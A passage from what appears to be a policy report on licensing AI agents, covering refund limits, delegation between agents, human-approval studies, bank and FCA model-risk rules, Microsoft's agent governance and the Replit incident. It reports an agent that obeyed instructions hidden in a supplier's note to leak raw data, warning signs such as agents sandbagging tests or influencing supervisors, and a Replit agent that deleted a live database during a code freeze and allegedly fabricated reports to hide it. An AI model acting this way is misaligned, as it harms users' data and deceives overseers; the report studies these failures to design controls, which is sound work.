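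The third phase, monitor and improve, lasts until the retailer retires the agent. The agent's manager must be able to reconstruct every consequential action from start to finish. If a customer disputes the handling of a $320 refund, the log should show the conversation, the courier record the agent consulted, the supervisor who approved the payment and what happened next. The retailer reruns its original tests at fixed intervals and adds awkward cases from live work. The Forum's warning signs include an agent accumulating credentials, trying to influence what its supervisors see or deliberately underperforming in tests. It advises immediate containment and investigation in any of these cases.

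The owners can use evidence from this phase to narrow the licence as well as widen it. Suppose fraudsters send the same photograph of a cracked kettle from 40 accounts and collect $1,900 in a weekend. That exceeds the retailer's $1,000 trigger, so the owners have to reconsider the licence. They might cut the solo limit to $25 until the agent can detect repeated photographs, and record the change and the reason for it in a new version of the licence.

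The playbook is weaker on model changes. In its appendix, the Forum calls for re-authorisation after incidents, drift (a gradual change in behaviour), or changes of scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier. It does not list a new model that does the same job with the same tools. Elsewhere it treats swapping models as one possible improvement and leaves the team to judge whether the change affects the agent's scope, authority, controls or tests. The team that wants the new model therefore also decides whether the change matters, a problem similar to the one with "significant" changes under an ATO. The retailer avoids this by naming a new model as a trigger in section G.

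The template also has a review schedule but no expiry date, so if the finance director forgets the six-month review, nothing in the template stops the agent. An ATO does expire. The retailer could do the same by making the agent's payment key expire two weeks after a missed review, which would give staff a strong reason to hold the review.

When the retailer retires the agent, the Forum wants a controlled handover in which staff revoke the agent's authority, remove its credentials, close any automated processes that still call it and assign its work to people or another system. Otherwise its key to the payment system may still work after the agent is retired.

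### Promotion gates

The Forum, like the cyber agencies, wants agents to earn wider authority. The retailer's promotion gate is the rule in section E that allows the solo limit to rise from $50 to $100. After the agent passes the gate, the owners still have to review the evidence and sign again before the licence widens.

Even a modest promotion affects other parts of the licence. Suppose 20 of the 50 daily requests that now go to supervisors are for $100 or less, with an average of $75. Supervisors would check 30 requests a day instead of 50. The agent would pay out another $1,500 a day by itself, for a total of about $6,300, so it would hit its $6,000 cap on an ordinary day. The owners would have to raise the cap too, which would increase the most that a successful fraud could cost them in a day.

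The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) also uses promotion gates, with agents advancing through four ranks, Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. Ranks make it easier to compare agents across a large company. ACAP seems safer in one respect because it ties each promotion to a workflow. A refund agent that has earned a $100 limit hasn't shown that it can negotiate with suppliers, but a title like "Senior" could lead a manager to think it has.

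### When one agent calls another

Agents increasingly hand work to one another, which creates a way around the limits on what each may do. A front-desk agent that cannot make payments could ask a refund agent to make one. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more power acts on behalf of one with less.

Under the Forum's approach, an agent may act only within the overlap between its own authority and that of the agent that called it. If *R* is the set of actions the refund agent is authorised to take and *C* is the set its caller is authorised to take, the refund agent may take only the actions in both sets, written *R* ∩ *C*. In a longer chain, an action must be in every agent's set, so adding an agent can reduce the authority but never increase it.

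| Caller | The caller's own authority | What the refund agent may do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-desk agent | Refunds up to $20 | Refunds up to $20 |
| Complaints agent | Refunds up to $200 | Up to $50 alone, and from $50 to $200 with a supervisor's approval |
| Purchasing agent | Payments to suppliers up to $10,000 | Nothing, because customer refunds are outside the caller's authority |

In the second row, the caller could have paid $200 without asking anyone, but the refund agent's own condition still applies above $50. The Forum does not say how conditions combine. Applying the stricter one seems the natural reading, because otherwise a caller with a higher limit could bypass the refund agent's checkpoint.

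Under this rule, the specialist refund agent cannot pay anybody at the request of a front-desk agent that only chats with customers and forwards their complaints. The front-desk agent has no authority over refunds, so the overlap contains none. The retailer can solve this by authorising the front-desk agent to request refunds up to $50 without giving it access to the payment system. Alternatively, it can license the two agents together, as the Forum recommends for agents that collaborate within one deployment. The playbook doesn't make clear where one deployment ends and another begins. This matters because a joint licence sets one boundary around the whole group, and somebody then has to limit what each member may ask of the others.

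The overlap rule also cannot stop two agents from together doing more than they should. Suppose the front-desk agent may give an unhappy customer a $20 voucher and the refund agent may refund $50. A customer who bought a $50 kettle could receive $70 while both agents stayed within their licences. The Forum acknowledges that a system of individually approved parts can still breach policy as a whole. The retailer needs a separate limit on the total a customer can receive from all its agents for one order.

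A single agent can cause the same kind of trouble through a series of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent may use email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

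### How much human approvers catch

The middle band of the retailer's licence, from $50 to $500, relies on supervisors noticing bad requests. The Forum itself says that people tire, defer to the agent, may lack the expertise to judge its reasoning and cannot keep up with it. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that the problem is serious.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. The researchers divided the volunteers into four equal groups and showed each group a different approval screen.

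| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

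Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step, which rearranged the same facts, may have helped too, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw more also refused more legitimate requests.

These rates give a rough idea of what the retailer's approval screen is worth. If two of the 50 mid-sized requests each day are unjustified, and requests in this band average $200, supervisors using the plainest screen would approve about $220 a day in bad refunds. With the best screen they would approve about $97, but would wrongly refuse nearly three more honest customers a day. Real supervisors might do better than unpaid volunteers from social media, but they might also do worse, because a person who sees two bad requests in 50 has more reason to stop looking than one who sees six in 12.

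The largest experiment gave the worst results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most human approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A supervisor spending the company's money would probably be more careful, though it is hard to say by how much.

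*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which people who do not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred only the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven, and participants approved them 46% of the time. The money was imaginary, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Even so, an automated check that refers the right actions to a person achieves little if the person then approves them.

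### How far the remedies go

The Forum's first remedy is to rotate approvers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend rotation, along with shifts and enforced breaks, because they think overseeing agents erodes the skills it requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation, and they did not test these measures. Anthropic's results suggest that rotation would help somewhat but not much, because it addresses fatigue and most of the testers were approving dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Even if rotation kept every reviewer as alert as the testers were early in a session, reviewers would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands.

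Regular exercises on cases with known answers look more promising. The retailer could insert a few false refund requests among the real ones and count how many each supervisor catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The risk owner also learns whether the checkpoint works, which signed approvals cannot show. If supervisors catch only half of the planted requests, the owners can lower the $500 ceiling or improve the screen. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to spot the planted cases and check the others less carefully.

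Another remedy is to keep checkpoints for consequential actions, so that people see fewer requests and take each one more seriously. Some evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users had turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Anthropic found that its users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This difference doesn't necessarily show that people review plans more carefully, because they may reject a plan they simply dislike, and most individual requests are harmless.

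The results for Yan's third group do not support the idea that fewer requests automatically produce better decisions. These participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them. Part of this may be selection, since people who chose "never" had already removed the actions they would have refused. But the group also blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions overall, compared with 60% among people who decided every case. This was one short simulation, so it cannot show what happens after months of work.

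In the same experiment, a "never" rule always blocked the action, although such rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision to the moment when they were most likely to say yes. In the retailer's licence, the ban on refunds above $500 is a "never" rule, so the retailer can expect it to hold. The middle band is an "ask" rule that depends on the supervisors' judgement, so the retailer should make it no wider than they can handle. The retailer has an advantage over Yan's participants, who had one rule for all spending, because it can set different rules for different amounts, products and customers.

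Fixed rules can also catch some of the multi-step failures that people miss. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and checks them against the user's instructions, then blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not assess. In 120 attack runs each, two small AI models carried out 52 and 58 forbidden actions without the block, and 6 and 7 with it. With the block, each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These were scripted attacks on weak models, and the monitor had a complete record of events, which a real company may not have. For the retailer, the equivalent is a rule that rejects a second refund on the same order, however reasonable the request looks, though rules of this kind cannot check whether the kettle was really broken.

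A second AI model can judge some of the cases that rules cannot. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers faced. It stopped a command that the human had approved in 800 cases, while the human stopped a command that the check had allowed in only 6. The Forum warns against relying solely on AI oversight for any critical boundary. This seems right for the $500 ceiling, where a fixed rule is simple and more reliable than either a model or a person. For the middle band, the retailer would benefit from having a model examine each request before a supervisor does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Yan's second group suggests that the retailer should require a written reason, or a second supervisor, before anyone approves a request that the model has flagged.

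Fraudsters will adapt to whatever combination the retailer chooses. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A fraudster might send dozens of plausible claims before a large false one. The approval screen should therefore take its facts from the order system and the payment log, not from the agent's own account of the case. The Forum also wants time limits for escalated requests, so that reviews keep pace with the agent. A request that nobody answers in time should go to another supervisor and never count as approved.

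Weak approval also undermines the promotion gate. Suppose supervisors have approved 98% of the agent's payment requests between $50 and $100, and the deployment owner cites this as a reason to let the agent make these payments without approval. The agent may nearly always be right, or the supervisors may have stopped reading the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they receive from agents. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a settled preference. An organisation should be just as careful about treating it as proof that an agent is reliable.

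The retailer needs evidence that does not depend on the checkpoint it is thinking of removing. An experienced employee could decide a random sample of requests without seeing the agent's recommendations, and the owners could then compare the employee's decisions with them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording a view first because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. The sample size depends on how many errors the owners will accept, but even ten requests a day would give them better evidence than the 98%.

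## Banks and their supervisors

Before the retailer widens its agent's powers, somebody with nothing to gain from the result needs to test the agent. Large banks already employ people to run such tests on models, the statistical formulas that estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. A bank that approves a model for a particular use is issuing an internal licence, and US banks have had official guidance on how to do this since 2011. Banks also have supervisors, public officials who inspect them and can ask to see the records.

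### How a bank approves a model

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin to bank chief executives. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017.

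Under SR 11-7, a bank listed each model in an inventory, had independent validators test and challenge it, and approved it before staff relied on it. Validators are independent if they neither built the system nor gain from its release. Banks usually split the work among three groups, called lines of defence. The table shows what each group would do with a model that predicts loan defaults.

| Role | Who does it | What they do with the loan model |
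|---|---|---|
| Build | Developers, with the lending staff who will use the model | State what the model is for, choose its data and test it on loans that played no part in building it |
| Challenge | Independent validators | Question the design, compare the predictions with what borrowers did and recommend limits on the model's use |
| Audit | Internal auditors | Check that the validators' work is rigorous, without repeating it |

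Suppose a bank's model predicts that 400 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 600 do, perhaps because the developers used data from years when few people lost their jobs. The validators would report that the model is too optimistic, and the bank could recalibrate it, add a margin to its estimates or stop using it for large loans. A year later, an auditor might find that 5 of 30 models in a sample went into use before validation was finished, which no test of a single model would have shown.

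The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, describes an effective validator as having enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough "organizational standing and influence" to get the problems fixed. Banks can easily neglect standing. If a validator finds an error in a loan model but has no power to delay the model's launch, the bank will still make the bad loans.

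Lending staff normally have to use their own bank's validators, so they have less scope than federal programme managers to look for a lenient reviewer. But the validators and the developers both report to the bank's chief executive, who may want the model launched. Supervisors are useful partly because they don't report to the chief executive.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or adopts "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation therefore has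 to link the omission to a breach of the law or to such practices before it has consequences for the bank.

The agencies still say validation generally comes before a model's first use, but they allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The model then has what amounts to a provisional licence, under which the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. The agencies also advise further analysis when a bank wants to use a model for a new purpose, so approval for car loans would not carry over to mortgages.

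SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving", and says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Agents would have fitted the guidance poorly anyway, because the agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and an agent mostly produces messages and actions.

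The exclusion can mean that SR 26-2 covers only part of a task. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to answer borrowers who have fallen behind on their loans. The agent reads a borrower's message, uses a loan model to estimate how likely that person is to default, and offers a payment break of up to three months. SR 26-2 applies to the loan model but not to the agent. The validators may have confirmed that the estimate is sound, while nobody has checked whether the agent looked up the right borrower or described the terms of the break correctly. The agencies warn that even a sound model is risky if it is misapplied, and an agent can make that mistake thousands of times a day.

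The bank would also struggle to reuse its existing tests. Validators can compare the loan model's estimate with what borrowers later did. They would find it much harder to tell whether the agent made the right offer, because the bank never sees what would have happened to the same borrower without the payment break. They would have to sample conversations and judge them, which takes more time and leaves more room for disagreement.

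Commentators disagree about what the agencies meant by the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers now have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* replies that the agencies left it out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it. The footnote supports the second explanation, but the complaint is fair in practice because SR 26-2 does not explain how to validate an agent.

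The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including agents. It does not seem to have appeared by early December, though this is hard to confirm. Their last such request on AI dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Banks would probably wait a good while for guidance even after the new request came out, since a request only collects opinions.

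A cautious bank can apply the old method to its agents voluntarily. It can list the payment-break agent in the inventory, have validators test it, and keep it out of use until they finish. Getting enough information from the supplier is likely to be the hard part. The agencies point out that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, and most agents run on a model that another company trained. The validators can still test how the agent behaves in the bank's own work, but they will know less about why it behaves that way.

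### What the Financial Stability Board asks for

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has addressed agents directly. In June 2026 it published a draft "menu of 12 sound practices" for financial institutions and invited comments until 22 July. It published the final version on 15 October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that four of the practices concern governance across the whole institution and eight cover an AI system from inception to retirement.

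Much of this work comes before deployment. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the fullest summary. At the bank with the payment-break agent, the board would first decide how much risk to take with AI. Managers would then assign responsibility for the agent, record its purpose, and assess its importance and the harm it could do. They would choose a model that suits the task, preferably one whose workings they can explain, or add other controls if no such model is practical. They would check that their data is accurate and complete, and test the agent more thoroughly if its work is riskier.

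The bank would also have to write down when the agent must ask a person for approval. The agent might have to ask about a break of more than three months, or when a borrower mentions a bereavement. As with the retailer, the bank would still have to test whether the people who answer catch bad requests. The FSB wants closer human oversight of more important or risky uses, and of systems that are more autonomous, more complex or harder to explain. UA.News' *FSB strengthens agentic AI oversight recommendations* reports that the board strengthened its advice on agents after reading the responses to its draft and seeing growing interest from financial firms.

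The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways, and that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains a new tool or receives new prompts. This matters for licensing because a manager who thinks of an agent as a new recruit may rely on a probation period. Six months of good work is fair evidence of how a person will behave in the seventh, but weaker evidence for an agent that gains access to the payment system that month.

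The comparison with staff still has some use. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a November speech that delegation is old and so is the risk that a delegate will not do what the principal wants. According to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he stressed governance and accountability and did not call for new rules. Hall's point is compatible with the FSB's, because a bank can use the familiar tools of delegation, such as spending limits and named managers, without assuming that an agent will fill the gaps in its instructions as an employee would.

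The FSB also wants banks to consider the risks of not adopting AI, such as falling behind competitors or detecting cyberattacks less well. This corrects a weakness of the ATO, under which officials were answerable for a leak but not for leaving a useful system in the queue. It could also become an easy excuse, because a manager can nearly always say that competitors are moving faster. A bank should at least ask for as much detail about the harm from waiting as about the harm from failure. Shortening a queue from nine days to one would be a much stronger reason to license the payment-break agent than a general fear of being left behind.

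The FSB cannot compel a bank to adopt these practices. National supervisors decide whether to take up its advice, and the draft described the practices as ones that institutions "could apply".

### Personal accountability in the UK

British regulators rely heavily on holding individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, people need the regulators' approval before they take the most senior jobs at a bank, and each is responsible for a defined part of it. If the bank breaks the rules in that part, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The head of retail banking who signs the payment-break agent's licence could therefore personally face FCA action if the agent breaks the rules. The regulators have vetted this manager, but not the agent.

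*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that the FCA's board commissioned, drew on 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted to change this system. Sheldon Mills, who led the review, agrees that the system still applies but says firms and regulators will have to work out how it operates as AI becomes more autonomous. He expects people to move from operating a tool towards observing an agent that acts continuously within agreed limits. Responsibility becomes harder to trace as this happens, especially when models change and firms depend on outside providers.

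Mills expects firms to extend their existing model risk management to these more complex systems, whereas the US agencies left agents out of theirs. The British approach keeps validators involved, but their work has to change. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the review calls for a shift from validation at deployment towards monitoring in live use, because AI models may update continuously, depend on third parties' inputs and produce plausible mistakes. Banks need both validation and monitoring, because too much reliance on monitoring would be risky for consequential actions. For example, monitoring can reveal that an agent has been giving borrowers the wrong terms, but only after some of them have accepted.

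On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its dealings with firms. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). In one case, described in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), a firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment. This resembles the validator's role, though a panel that reads proposals will not find faults that only show up in testing.

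Some other firms lacked any formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, a law firm's summary. Some had deployed tools before deciding who governed them, so when risks emerged nobody had a clear way to escalate them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Another firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it ran a small but relevant test on a sample of consumers, who found the wording clearer.

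The FCA also warns that manual checks can give a firm false comfort while problems with the model remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) concludes that a firm whose staff repeatedly have to step in should consider changing the model or how it uses it. For example, if staff at the bank overturn one in five of the agent's decisions on payment breaks, the bank should narrow the agent's licence before it hires more reviewers.

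According to the same summary, the FCA expects senior managers to own the risks from the design stage and to understand enough to challenge the people who build the system, though they do not have to be technical experts. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the authority to intervene. It is still unclear what would count as reasonable steps for an agent that changes every few weeks, and firms may not find out until the FCA brings a case.

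The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of firms' AI use a week later. According to Legal 500, 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Most respondents with agents have probably not yet had to make the hardest licensing decisions, though the survey is not enough to tell whether the same is true of the whole sector.

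Two other results are less reassuring. Controls on data risk before deployment were more common than continuing monitoring, which Mills wants firms to strengthen. For the most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. They may also have done their own tests, but the FCA's case studies include firms that accepted such assurances without testing them.

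### Keeping a register of agents

Validators can only test the agents they know about. The old model inventory solved this problem for statistical models, and Lewis Silkin says the FCA now encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents. A useful entry records who owns the agent, what it may do, what it can access and which controls apply. Here is part of an invented register for the bank with the payment-break agent.

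| Agent | Owner | What it may do alone | Data it can reach | Model | Last validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment breaks | Head of collections | Offer a break of up to three months | Loan accounts | Supplier X | March |
| Overdraft fees | Head of customer service | Refund one fee a year per customer | Current accounts | Supplier X | June |
| Card fraud | Head of fraud | Freeze a card for up to 24 hours | Card payments | Supplier X | None yet |
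| Loan papers | Head of lending | Nothing, as it drafts summaries for staff | Loan applications | Supplier Y | January |

The register shows that the card-fraud agent can leave a customer unable to pay for a hotel room, and that nobody independent has tested it. It also shows that three of the four agents run on Supplier X's model. The bank has to re-authorise all three if the supplier replaces that model, and loses all three on the same day if the supplier withdraws it. An owner looking at only one licence could easily miss this shared dependence.

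According to National Law Review, the FCA found that one firm had to redesign a product when the underlying model was retired, while another had designed its service so that it did not depend on a single provider. The FCA suggests that firms negotiate contracts that require suppliers to notify them of model changes. Without such notice, a licence for a named version has limited use, because the bank may not know that the version has changed.

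Employees may not think to register the agents they build, which is why the cyber agencies want systems to refuse access to any unregistered agent. Entries also go out of date. If the head of collections in the table has left the bank, for example, nobody in practice owns the payment-break agent. The bank could check the register against its payroll and login records every month, which would find most of the departed owners and some of the missing agents.

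Banks will soon also need to know about their customers' AI agents. On 24 November the FCA updated *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on its expectations of firms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should prepare for customers who send AI agents to deal with them. A bank has to work out whether it is talking to an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. It should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all. The bank's own register will not help, because the customer granted the agent's authority. The FCA plans a shared framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, but has said little about how it would work.

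### What supervision adds to an internal licence

None of these bodies approves a bank's agent before the bank uses it. The closest thing in Britain is authorisation by the FCA, which a company may need before it offers an agent that makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice. This external approval covers the activity rather than the agent, so a bank that already has permission to lend could presumably replace its lending staff with an agent without applying again. Firms can also get help from the FCA's AI Lab to develop and test agents, but this is voluntary.

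Supervision means that someone outside the bank may read the licence. The person who signs it knows that an examiner could ask two years later why a card-fraud agent went live without validation, and that an answer invented afterwards will probably be unconvincing. The effect of this pressure is hard to measure. The FCA chose its case studies itself and does not name the firms, so the studies cannot show how common each practice is or whether the careful firms had fewer accidents. The American agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience in support of SR 26-2 but do not publish a comparison of banks that validated their models well with banks that did not.

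British and American examiners can also do different things with the record. A British supervisor can ask which senior manager was responsible and what steps that person took. An American examiner who opens the payment-break agent's file has no agreed description of a good validation to compare it with. The examiner could object to an obviously reckless decision but would find it difficult to criticise a mediocre test.

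Supervisors can see across many banks, which an individual bank cannot do. Mills worries that firms relying on similar models, data and suppliers could behave alike and fail together. For example, ten banks might each license a card-fraud agent built on Supplier X's model, and each might validate it properly. If an update then made the model flag a common type of payment as suspicious, all ten agents would start freezing cards at once. Each bank's licence limits its agent to a 24-hour freeze, which is tolerable for a customer with a working card from another bank but much worse if that card is frozen too. Mills wants the FCA to build its own AI tools to look for such patterns across firms.

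The weakness of supervision is that it comes late. A bank can refund an overdraft fee that its agent charged wrongly, so it does little harm if the examiner finds the error a year later. The harm is harder to undo when a borrower has lost a home because an agent refused a payment break. The FCA has tried to shorten the delay by saying that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss might be a batch of wrongly frozen cards that an employee released before anyone else noticed. The regulator will hear of it only if the bank's monitoring catches it, and in the survey monitoring was less common than checks before deployment.

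## Technology companies: an approval scheme and two failures

Few technology companies have an examiner who can ask to see how they license their agents, so outsiders learn about it mainly from what the companies publish and from accidents. Microsoft has published a good deal about how it approves the agents its employees build. The two best-documented accidents involved customers of much smaller companies, Replit and Railway, and in each an AI agent deleted a live database. The *Financial Times* also reported a failure at Amazon, but Amazon disputes what happened.

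### How Microsoft approves its employees' agents

Microsoft's IT department sets the rules for agents that staff build for use inside the company. The main source is Microsoft's guide for other organisations, *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. Conference slides from April (Microsoft, 2026) add the rules for releasing agents.

Microsoft sells the tools it recommends, including Agent 365, its product for tracking agents. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), and Microsoft's IT department calls itself "Customer Zero" for it. The guide and the slides explain the rules in useful detail, but neither reports how many agents the reviewers have refused or how many have caused harm.

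The rules depend mainly on which tool the employee used and how widely the agent will be available.

| Building tool | What the agent can do | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent builder | Answer questions from documents on a SharePoint site, Microsoft's system for sharing files | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answer questions from websites and a wider set of company sources | None |
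| Copilot Studio | Carry out tasks in other systems, including changing data | Five reviews for the company-wide catalogue, but none listed for sharing with up to ten people |
| Microsoft Foundry, for professional developers | Automate whole workflows through APIs | The same five reviews for the catalogue or for release as an app in Teams, the company's chat software |

The five reviews cover security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI and the environment in which the employee built the agent. Specialists in each field carry them out. One Microsoft agent that answers employees' IT and HR questions also needed a review by European works councils, which represent staff, because it could access personal information.

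Agents in the first two rows need no review because they can only read. Microsoft relies on its existing rules about who may see which documents, and takes an agent down if someone complains. This is a platform-wide licence like the Pentagon's, but for a narrower set of agents. The approach works less well if a shared agent runs with its maker's permissions, because a junior employee could then ask a manager's agent about a file the employee cannot open. The slides list this among the risks to assess.

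The slides also sort agents into four colours, based on factors such as the data they handle, whether they can change anything and how much autonomy they have. Green agents get automatic approval, yellow agents go live while still under review, amber agents must wait for approval, and red agents need a special exception. Microsoft does not publish the cut-offs, but a refund agent that pays customers by itself would surely be amber or red. Going live during a review seems reasonable for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but would make little sense for one that moves money.

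Compared with the Forum's template, the scheme has two gaps. Only the responsible AI review, whose principles include reliability, comes close to assessing whether the agent does its job well. Agents have owners, but neither document describes a separate risk owner.

The number of people who use an agent is also an imperfect guide to its risk. An agent used by only ten people in a finance department could change every supplier's bank details. Microsoft says that agents able to change data need more review, but the guide lists the five reviews only for agents intended for wide release. The rules in the slides look stricter. An employee's personal environment for building agents has one owner, allows no sharing and blocks certain actions, and a team that wants a shared environment must request it and go through compliance reviews.

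### Keeping track of them

By August 2026 Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of agents, and Redmond Channel Partner reports that reviewing them by hand had become impractical. Agent 365 keeps a register of each agent's owner, status and intended users, and the tool used to build it. Administrators use automatic rules to decide which agents to examine first, based on the agents' permissions, connections to other systems and usage.

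Professional developers have to register each new agent, and Microsoft expects it to meet company policy within 14 days. In the IT department's experience, agents mostly fall out of compliance when the policy changes. This is another reason to give licences an expiry date, because an unchanged agent can still end up breaking the rules.

Microsoft generally requires every agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee. It deletes agents that have no owner or do not comply. It does not enforce ownership for the simplest agents, which have no files or actions, because little can go wrong if someone takes one over, but it still deletes them when they are left without an owner. A personal agent is deleted when its maker leaves the company. A team can keep its agent as long as it continues to confirm that it needs the agent and takes responsibility for it.

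The second owner is a sensible precaution, because without one a resignation could shut down an agent that a whole department relied on. It is less clear how consistently Microsoft applies these rules. In April the slides still marked some of the automation as "TBD", and in August the company acknowledged that its support for managing agents over their lifetime was unfinished.

### Replit and the code freeze

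Replit sells a service that lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent such changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been instructed to show all proposed changes before making them, and Lemkin accused it of inventing reports and user data to hide what had happened.

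Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive apologised, so the main facts are fairly secure. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state.

The agent could reach the live database as part of its ordinary work, and Replit's fix suggests that the platform had not properly separated that database from the development copy. An internal licence would have had to specify which database the agent could change. If Lemkin had tried to write a licence limiting changes to the development copy, he would probably have found that he could not enforce it, which would have been a good reason to keep real records out of the project.

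The freeze was only an instruction from Lemkin telling the agent to stop, with no separate check to enforce it. A language model receives an instruction as text, along with the rest of the conversation, and produces its next step from all of it. The instruction makes a forbidden step less likely, but nothing compares the step with the instruction before it happens. An enforced limit is a check in a separate program that refuses a forbidden request whatever the model has produced. An engineer could have enforced the freeze by removing the agent's permission to change the database until the freeze was over.

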